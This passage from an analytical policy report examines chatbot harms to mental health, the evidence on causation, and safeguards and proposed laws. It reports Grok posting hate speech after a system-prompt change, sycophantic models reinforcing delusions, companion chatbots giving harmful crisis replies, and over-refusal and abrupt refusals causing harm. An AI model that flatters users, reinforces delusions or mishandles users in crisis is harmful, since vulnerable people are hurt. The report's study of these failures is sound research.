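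xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and paused Grok's replies. Its later explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blamed different instructions. A code update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back some old ones, which stayed active for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions to find the culprits. It singled out lines that told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should "keep it engaging". In a thread full of hate speech, Grok therefore produced more of it.

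KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports that the company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is only partly convincing, because none of the quoted instructions mentions Jews or Hitler. The hateful content must have come from what the model had learned or from the posts it was reading. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) concludes that Grok's training and its source material probably both contributed. A model with firmer safety training might have responded to the same instructions with rudeness at worst.

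Two months earlier, Grok had repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, after what xAI called an unauthorised change to the system prompt. After one such incident, a company could be expected to test any change to the system prompt on a few hundred hostile posts before releasing it.

### Engineering limits and business choices

Nobody yet knows how to train a model that never flatters, or one whose safeguards work as well after a thousand messages as they do after one, so no developer could comply with a law that required either. A law could reasonably require developers to test models on conversations as long as the ones people actually have, and to provide a backup, such as human review, for when the model's safeguards weaken.

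Launching the GPT-4o update despite the testers' doubts was a business choice, and so was telling Grok to be engaging and unafraid of giving offence. Both companies changed the instructions within hours of deciding that something was wrong. A company would struggle to argue that avoiding such mistakes is technically impossible, so the case for a mandate is stronger here. Legislators could require a sycophancy test before each launch and a trial of any major change to a system prompt, with some delay as the main drawback.

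Some business choices deserve more protection than others. For example, an adult may want an affectionate chatbot. American courts would probably protect a company's decision to tell its chatbot to be politically incorrect, but a state might find it easier to require the company to test the effects of that instruction than to ban it.

Companies can't yet stop safeguards from weakening as a chat grows, but they decide how long a chat may run. The longest conversation in the Stanford logs reached 5,067 messages, and the operator could have ended it thousands of messages earlier. A limit would annoy novelists and programmers with good reasons to continue, and it could cut off someone in distress. But a company that allows unlimited conversations because customers like them has accepted a known risk, and a regulator can fairly ask what it has done to reduce that risk.

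## How often harm follows and whether the chatbot caused it

To judge how much damage chatbots do, legislators would need to know how often chatbots write harmful replies, how many users are in distress, and how many injuries would not have happened without a chatbot. People often quote one of these numbers as if it were another. But a reader may ignore a harmful reply, and a suicidal user might have been just as suicidal without the chatbot. There are decent figures for harmful replies in tests and rough ones for users in distress, but nobody has a credible figure for injuries caused by chatbots.

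### Harmful replies and distressed users

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published the broadest independent test of chatbot replies. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and invented users in a mental health crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce deliberately made many of the invented users difficult, so these rates are probably higher than in real conversations with people in crisis. OpenAI has estimated that an update in October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies in real mental health conversations by 65% to 80%, but it didn't give the starting rate.

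The best figures on distressed users also come from the company, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Weekly users affected, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.8 million |

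The last column applies OpenAI's October 2025 percentages to the 1.2 billion weekly users it reported in September 2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer percentages. It had just over 800 million weekly users at the time of the estimates, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, which gives about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other rows. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added.

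OpenAI acknowledges that something this rare is difficult to detect. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,500 out of a million users are planning suicide, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It flags 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, or about 2,350 in total. If it wrongly flagged two in every thousand instead, the total would rise to about 3,350, even though the same number of users were planning suicide. This is why OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

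The weekly figure also leaves the yearly share uncertain. It could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, to nearly 8%, if different people did each week.

Definitions matter just as much. An analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, which epocrates summarises for doctors, found that 0.21% were about mental health if researchers counted only identifiable real people seeking help for a psychological problem. The figure depended almost entirely on how they defined a conversation about mental health. Surveys of users give much higher numbers. *Current Real-World Use of Large Language Models for Mental Health* reports that 24% of the American adults it surveyed used language models for their mental health, while Pew found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support. Both survey figures could be right, because someone can ask about insomnia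 without thinking of it as emotional support.

The people in the 24% had poorer mental health than other adults, and many had trouble paying for treatment. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect.

### How many suicides to expect anyway

The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, the latest year it covers. UN News (2025) gives the rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. If OpenAI's weekly users died by suicide at that rate, and chatbots neither caused nor prevented any suicides, the expected number of deaths would be:

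1,200,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 107,000 a year

That is about 2,000 a week. If one in ten of these people had mentioned suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, there would be more than 10,000 distressing transcripts a year, even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide.

The true figure could be well above or below 107,000. The rate of 8.9 is age-standardised, or adjusted to a standard mix of ages (IASP, *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts*, 2025), and ChatGPT's users have a different mix. Rates also vary by region, from 4.0 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, which would give between 48,000 and 138,000 deaths. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* adds that 97 countries, with about 61% of the world's suicides, lack good enough death records, so WHO relies on models for them. Even so, tens of thousands of ChatGPT users would die by suicide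 each year even if the chatbot had no effect.

A count of known cases therefore can't establish chatbots' average effect. If chatbots raised the suicide rate among users by 1%, about 1,070 more people would die each year. The global rate fell by about the same percentage, from 9.0 to 8.9, between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A 1% increase or decrease caused by chatbots could easily go unnoticed among such changes.

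Counting lawsuits can miss deaths in which a chatbot played a part, because most families never see the chat logs and few of those who do will sue. Defenders of chatbots can therefore misuse the same arithmetic by citing a few dozen lawsuits against 107,000 expected deaths as reassurance. Deaths that a chatbot prevented are even harder to count, since there is no event for a journalist to report.

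An average can also hide both harms and benefits. If chatbots caused 1,000 suicides a year and prevented another 1,000, the suicide rate would stay the same, but a safeguard that stopped chatbots from causing suicides without reducing the number they prevent would be well worth having.

### What one transcript can establish

A transcript can still be strong evidence about one person, because it may contain details that would be unlikely if the chatbot had played no part. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives the effect of such evidence:

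odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the chatbot contributed ÷ probability if it did not)

Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a chatbot contributed to a death. In the transcript, the person mentions suicidal thoughts and the chatbot recommends a helpline. That exchange is about equally likely whether or not the chatbot contributed, so the odds hardly change. In another transcript, the person has decided to tell his mother about his suicidal thoughts that night, the chatbot talks him out of it, and he dies the next morning without having told her. If the investigator thinks that sequence is 20 times as likely if the chatbot contributed as if it didn't, the odds become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%.

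The 20 is a judgement, and a careful investigator would try to test it by checking whether the person had the same plan before he opened the chat, whether he learned something from the chatbot that he then used, and whether he said that a reply had changed his mind. Messages to friends, medical records and the exact times can help answer these questions.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and thought her job search was the cause. Her chat log recorded thoughts that nobody else knew about, but it can't show whether she would have told someone if she had not had a chatbot.

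Doctors also find it hard to tell whether a chatbot caused a patient's delusions. "AI-associated psychosis" describes cases in which delusions began or worsened during heavy chatbot use, but it is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients who use language models, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they do. In one case of mania, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. That seems sensible, since drugs were also involved. By contrast, the doctors who treated the man who ate sodium bromide knew what had caused his psychosis, but they didn't know what ChatGPT had told him.

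### Trials of ordinary chatbots

Randomised trials avoid much of this guesswork. They assign people by chance to different chatbots, or to none, so the groups should otherwise be similar.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, people became slightly less lonely but also spent less time socialising. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else, such as a holiday or a change of season, could explain both changes.

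People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is the result critics quote most often, but the researchers did not randomise how long people talked. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps, but a breakup in the second week, for example, could still have made someone lonelier and led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

The randomized comparisons gave mixed results. For the same amount of use, people assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely than people assigned to text, but this advantage shrank or disappeared with heavy use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than a free choice of topic did, but less dependent on the chatbot. This trial gives little support for a law against intimate conversation.

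In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States $40 a week to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or, in the control group, one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the control group by 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the average person in the two-week group would be less lonely than about 54% of the control group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not measurably change.

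About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so toxic content probably had little to do with the result. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment, although only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who had just given up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. This experiment is the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use causes some harm on average, and the harm is small.

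Another trial compared an AI companion with word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people used one or the other daily for 21 days, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Enthusiasts and critics of companions both have reason to be disappointed, but the trial was too small to say much. For a simple comparison, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

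n = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, and the formula gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting it. An effect of 0.10 would need about 1,570 people per group. With about 90 per group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, four times the effect Zhao and colleagues found. Their trial needed fewer people than the formula suggests because they measured each participant several times.

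None of these trials was designed to detect rare but severe harm. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, or two and a half hours in total, whereas people in the study of 391,562 messages had conversations thousands of messages long. If a chatbot caused a severe breakdown in one user in 10,000, there would be a 91% chance that none of the 981 people in a trial had one.

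### Trials of flattery

Researchers can also test one feature of a chatbot while keeping everything else the same. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people. In the longest, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks.

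At the end of the study, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. Those with the flattering chatbot spent just as much time with others, and they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The researchers' explanation for the lower satisfaction is that a chatbot that always understands makes real people seem less understanding by comparison.

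This is good evidence that sycophancy has a harmful effect, because the two chatbots had the same instructions on tone and style and differed only in how they treated the user's views. But the effect was modest, and three weeks is too short to tell whether it grows or people get used to it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose the flattering one as the one they would most like to keep using.

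An earlier experiment had a weaker comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people each had a live conversation with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as unreasonable. Any difference between the groups could come from the flattery, the criticism or both. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the neutral chatbot.

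### Companions and therapy chatbots

People who use companion chatbots for a year may differ from people who try one for three weeks in a trial. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. People who kept using chatbots intensively, as companions or to confide in, had lower well-being, and this link was mainly explained by their spending less time with other people in person.

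The link was weak, and 63% of the original participants were missing from the second survey. People the chatbot had badly harmed might have dropped out, but so might people who were doing fine and had lost interest. The second survey also measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Someone who had become depressed might have stopped seeing friends and then turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern.

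Claims that chatbots help people need the same scrutiny. Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and appeared to help prevent suicide. The suicide finding comes from a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3% of whom said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The finding deserves attention, but those students can't know what would have happened without Replika, just as bereaved families can't know what would have happened without ChatGPT. People Replika had failed to help were also less likely to be surveyed, since they may have stopped using it or died.

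Therapy chatbots have somewhat better evidence. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. They gave it to about half of 210 adults for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by about half among the Therabot users who had depression. They also fell in the waiting-list group, though by less, and only the difference between the groups counts as a benefit. It is also easy for a treatment to outperform a waiting list, because the people on it get no attention and know they aren't being treated. Staff monitored the Therabot conversations and could step in, so the results don't apply to someone who confides in ChatGPT without supervision.

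### Records from clinics

Clinical records can pick up severe harm that trials miss. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Two researchers read the notes and judged that 38 patients had suffered potentially harmful consequences. The most common was worse delusions, with eleven cases.

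*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* looked for reports "compatible with" harm. An AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) presented this as a finding that chatbots can worsen symptoms, which is more than the patients' notes can support. The study had no comparison with similar patients who did not use chatbots, and a patient whose delusions are already getting worse may start discussing them with a chatbot as well as with other people.

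Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but that is not the rate of harm, because it leaves out patients who never mentioned a chatbot and those whose doctors never asked or didn't write down the answer. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of such notes has been increasing, which could mean more harm, more chatbot use or more doctors who know to ask. The lead researcher, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, thinks there is already enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. This is reasonable advice for patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, since they lose little by being careful.

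Clinicians' surveys mostly measure use. In an American Psychological Association survey that JCOTS cites, 35% of psychologists said they had patients who treated a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. That figure doesn't measure what share of patients did so, or whether they got better or worse. JCOTS also notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots within a year. These cases show that the problem is real, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because reporters look for crises.

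### Teenagers

JCOTS describes the scientific evidence on minors as limited, though many of the proposed laws are about them. Researchers can't assume that the adult results apply to 14-year-olds, who may be easier to influence but also often have parents and teachers who notice when something is wrong.

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. These figures make it less likely that ChatGPT dominates most teenagers' lives. But 2% of ten million teenagers would be 200,000, and the worst cases on record involve heavy users. The report measures only time, so it doesn't show whether a teenager in a long session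 was revising chemistry or in despair.

### People who never used the chatbot

Causation is often much easier to establish when the victim never used the chatbot. If a woman posts a holiday photograph and Grok publicly replies with a generated picture of her in a bikini, the picture is the injury, or a large part of it. Nobody has to ask whether she would have been sexualised in that thread anyway, because the thread records the request, the picture and the time. xAI could argue that the same user might have found another app, but another app would not usually have posted the result where her friends could see it.

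One case is therefore enough to prove that Grok caused harm. It is still unclear how badly each person suffered and how many people appear in the roughly 3 million pictures, since some women may appear in dozens of them.

Harm from a false accusation is a little harder to trace to the chatbot. It is easy to believe that Arve Hjalmar Holmen was distressed when ChatGPT falsely called him a murderer. To show that he also lost friends or work because of it, he would need to find someone else who had received a similar answer and believed it, which is difficult because ChatGPT's replies are private.

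Most of the difficulties in the suicide cases also apply to violence. The attacker decides to act, and he may have had the same plan before he used the chatbot. His chat log can still be evidence that the chatbot contributed, for example if it gave him information he could not easily have found elsewhere.

### Data that would settle the dispute

The easiest way to improve the evidence would be to give researchers access to company logs. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that Jared Moore, who led the study of 391,562 messages, had come to think that simulations were not enough to understand what happens to real people. With logs from a random sample of heavy users, researchers could count harmful replies in real use and add the comparison group that his study lacked. The privacy problems look manageable, since Transluce has already released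 a dataset, made with help from OpenAI and Anthropic, on how real users discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

Researchers could not tell from logs alone who went to hospital afterwards, so they would also need the link to health records that Prinstein proposed to the Senate. They could then compare each patient's chatbot use in the week before an emergency with the same patient's use in ordinary weeks. This would account for differences between people, such as poverty or a family history of illness, but a worsening illness might still be driving people to the chatbot. If heavy use usually began after the symptoms, the case against chatbots would be much weaker.

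The most convincing evidence would come from introducing a new safeguard in stages. A company could choose at random which regions or accounts get it first, and researchers could compare the groups until everyone has it. For an outcome as rare as suicide, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates without and with the safeguard. A study would need about 17 million people in each group for a year to detect a 10% fall, from 8.9 to 8.0 per 100,000. No university could recruit that many, but OpenAI could run the study with less than 3% of its users. Detecting a 1% fall would take about 1.75 billion people per group, so even a trial on every ChatGPT user would probably miss an effect of a thousand deaths a year.

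Suicide attempts are a more practical measure than deaths. WHO suggests that there may be more than 20 attempts for every adult who dies by suicide, and at 20 times the rate the study would need about 840,000 people per group. Hospitals miss many attempts, which would raise that number, and randomising whole regions instead of individual accounts would raise it further, but a large chatbot company could still run the study.

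It would be wrong to withhold a safeguard that good evidence already supports. But when a safeguard might help, do nothing, or drive people away from the only place they talk about suicide, introducing it to users in a random order is fairer than it sounds. Companies already often release updates to some users before others.

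## Whether safeguards work and what they cost

Most tests of safeguards measure what a chatbot writes, and few track what happens to the people who read it. A safeguard can therefore score well without anyone knowing whether it prevents injuries. The drawbacks are often easier to identify, and many affect people who were never in danger, such as a novelist whose chat stops in the middle of a scene.

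### Safe answers instead of flat refusals

Older safety training taught a model to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. This approach can fail because of a small change in wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used two wordings to ask the company's o3 model for the same technical details about lighting a firework compound. The model answered the neutral wording in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more sinister.

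Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a full set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation. But a slightly unsafe reply that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would get a higher reward, 0.72, so a lot depends on how strictly the grader marks small violations.

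The researchers' fairest comparison was between two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. Each model wrote four replies to each of about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT users, and another model graded them. In the controlled pair, the new training made replies to ambiguous requests safer. It also made the safe replies to malicious requests more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale, although failures on malicious requests for illicit help rose slightly. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, but it was also a better model in other ways, so the difference can't be attributed to the new training alone.

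People who had not seen OpenAI's policies compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% of the old model's. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30% of the time. The method seems to reduce the helpfulness lost to safety more than it reduces the number of unsafe replies. The remaining unsafe replies were also milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

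The main tests covered illicit behaviour, sexual content, hate speech and private information, but not self-harm, so they provide no evidence about suicidal users. Results from later models, such as GPT-6 Astra, suggest that safety and helpfulness can keep improving together. Refusal of plainly harmless requests is also fairly rare now, at 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's own tests of its website.

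### Twenty-five chatbots and three emergencies

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that some companies handle crises much better than others. The researchers tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general-purpose assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager in three situations (suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and drug or alcohol use), which produced 75 conversations. Two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from.

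| Result | General-purpose chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate reply | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic reply | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed further care | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |

Companion chatbots did worse even on empathy, which is supposedly their selling point. In the sexual assault scenario, one chatbot replied, "I fear your actions may have attracted unwanted attention," according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

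General-purpose and companion chatbots were available at the same time and rely on the same kind of model. Since the ten general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately in 25 of 30 conversations, the companies that make companion chatbots could probably have done much better than 10 of 45. Some of these companies had apparently given the problem little thought, since only seven of the fifteen companion chatbots had a published policy on self-harm, compared with all ten general-purpose chatbots. The three conversations with each chatbot weren't independent, which makes the exact percentages less certain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 61 percentage points.

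The study can't show that better replies lead to fewer injuries. Nobody in it was in danger, and a real teenager might read a good referral and close the app. Many of the lawsuits over suicides concern ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Ryan Brewster, the lead author, also told Science News that the general quality of the advice was hard to judge because his team had not compared it with what clinicians would say.

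### After the chatbot has named a helpline

By September 2026, the leading chatbots could all carry out the first step of a crisis protocol, which is to recommend outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts, turned down suggestions of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. The chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of the conversations.

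After that, the chatbots differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help once the user had declined it, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten refusals. It isn't obvious which is better. The Claude models kept asking whether the user was safe, but Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever did after the change of subject. Suicide-prevention courses teach laypeople to find out what is keeping a person from getting help, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about this.

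The researchers also tested two successive versions of each of five chatbots, and in every case the newer version stopped suggesting help after fewer refusals from the user. In OpenAI's two product lines, the average number of refusals before the chatbot stopped fell by about half. This is worrying, although the tests used developer interfaces without system prompts, and nobody yet knows how much persistence helps. Real users might also find repeated helpline referrals maddening.

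Naming a helpline costs the operator almost nothing, but it may not achieve much by itself. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to a chatbot for comfort or advice. A chatbot had at some point suggested professional or crisis support to 89% of them, and nearly all of those people approved. Yet the suggestion had no detectable link with contacting a professional. People whose chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. They may have had more people to contact in the first place, but the suggestion costs so little that it is worth testing in a trial.

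### The arithmetic of false alarms

A classifier that looks for users in crisis has to find a few people among a very large number. The share of its alarms that are true is:

c × d ÷ (c × d + (1 − c) × w)

Here c is the share of users in crisis, d is the share of those users the classifier detects, and w is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide. A classifier that detects 90% of them correctly flags 1,350 people and misses 150. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it raises 9,985 false alarms, so only about 12% of its alarms are correct.

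| Users in crisis, per million | Others wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 1,500 | 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only displays a helpline number, seven unnecessary banners for every useful one seem acceptable. The same ratio would be intolerable if each alarm sent the police to someone's home. An operator can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but then it will miss more people in crisis.

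Few public figures exist for the error rates of operators' own crisis classifiers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest measurement. It gave 15 chatbots 112 invented psychiatric cases and asked the chatbots themselves how soon each person needed care. They underestimated the urgency of 5.5% of the emergencies, but 97.1% of all their mistakes were recommending more urgent care than the case required. They correctly judged only about a fifth of the intermediate cases, which needed an assessment within a week.

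The chatbots' confidence ratings would not help a reviewer sort these alarms, because the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies they underestimated. Clinicians also found the task difficult, and any two of them agreed on a case only 63% of the time. Each chatbot received all the relevant facts in one message, typically over 500 words long. Real users leave facts out, and Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test whether the chatbots would have asked for them.

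Indirect language is another common cause of missed alarms. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, finds that chatbots now respond much better to direct statements about suicide. But in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small test of ten therapy and companion chatbots, three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". Common Sense Media (2025) calls such signs "missed breadcrumbs". The sleepless driver's message would be even harder to catch, since he feels wonderful and mentions neither death nor distress.

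### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts depend on a classifier, and sometimes on a person who checks its results. If teenagers were in crisis at the rate in the first row of the table, nearly nine in ten unchecked alerts would alarm a family needlessly. The rate may well be higher among teenagers, in which case a larger share of the alerts would be correct. A reviewer can remove many of the false alerts, as Meta's system is meant to do, but this takes time and requires a stranger to read the conversation.

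OpenAI's alerts appear to have had the opposite fault, missing conversations that should have triggered them. In October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute published a test of ChatGPT for Teens that used more than 4,000 prompts, some of them from before the mode's launch. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on a new account linked to a parent's. She talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert. On another account, a tester wrote for half an hour and mentioned making a plan to end it, but no alert followed. Even an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder triggered none.

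OpenAI objected that a link between a parent's and a teenager's account takes several hours to become active (송, 2026, *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*). If the testers started before the link was active, their results may not apply to accounts linked for weeks. But a worried parent might well link the accounts on the day it matters most, and would need a clear warning that the link doesn't work yet.

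Alerts can also take away a teenager's privacy, which is especially serious if the parent is part of the problem. Some teenagers may stop confiding in the chatbot, or move to one that tells nobody. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of adults, the most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%). A teenager who feels the same way might see an alert to her mother as what she was trying to avoid.

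### Pausing the chat for human review

California's proposed PAUSE Act, by Assembly member Gail Pellerin, would go further by requiring chatbots to pause some conversations. It would apply when a user makes a "credible crisis expression", a statement that in context reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to show a warning and the 988 crisis line number. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. The moderator could end the pause, close the account or notify the authorities, depending on the operator's published policy. An earlier version required a pause of only 20 minutes, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), which reproduces the amended text.

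Requiring two expressions should reduce false alarms, but the size of the reduction depends on why the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose everyone in crisis writes two such messages, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. If its mistakes were random, it would wrongly flag only about 100 of the million users twice and correctly flag 1,215 twice, so 92% of pauses would be justified. But someone who writes about a suicidal character once will probably do so again. If half of the people wrongly flagged once triggered a second false alarm, almost 5,000 pauses would be unnecessary, and only about 20% of all pauses would be justified.

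Reviewing those roughly 6,200 conversations would take about 520 hours at five minutes each. If they all came in one week, an operator would need 13 full-time reviewers for every million users. Large companies can afford that more easily than small ones. The users would have to wait for the review, for which the bill sets no deadline, and an employee would read some of their most private messages.

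The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, argues for the pause in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), saying that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of suicide, often within minutes. But the moderator only has to be an employee or agent of the operator, not a counsellor, and doesn't have to talk to the user. Research on crisis counselling therefore supports referring users to 988 more than it supports switching off the chatbot. Users who don't call may spend the pause alone or with another chatbot.

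Human review has also failed for other reasons. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting but did not alert the police, and the attacker opened another account. A rule about when to contact the authorities might have mattered more than the pause.

AB 1988 passed two Assembly committees by 14–0 and 16–0 (Assembly Committee on Appropriations, 2026), and then the full Assembly. Three Senate hearings in June 2026 did not take place, at Pellerin's request, and the bill was still in the Senate on 3 July. The technology trade association CCIA (2026), which also opposed AB 1064, objected that the bill would cover speech by people who weren't in crisis, endanger privacy and fix the wording of warnings that should change with clinical practice. The arithmetic supports the first objection,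 at least for a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate. Legislators could address the last objection by letting a health agency update the wording.

### Whether a refusal can hurt

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that suddenly ending an emotional conversation can itself cause harm, which they call "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm". They compare it to a therapist dropping a patient without warning. A person who has just revealed something painful may feel rejected or ashamed and be less willing to ask for help again. The comparison is plausible, but the paper is a research proposal based on theory and a few accounts from users.

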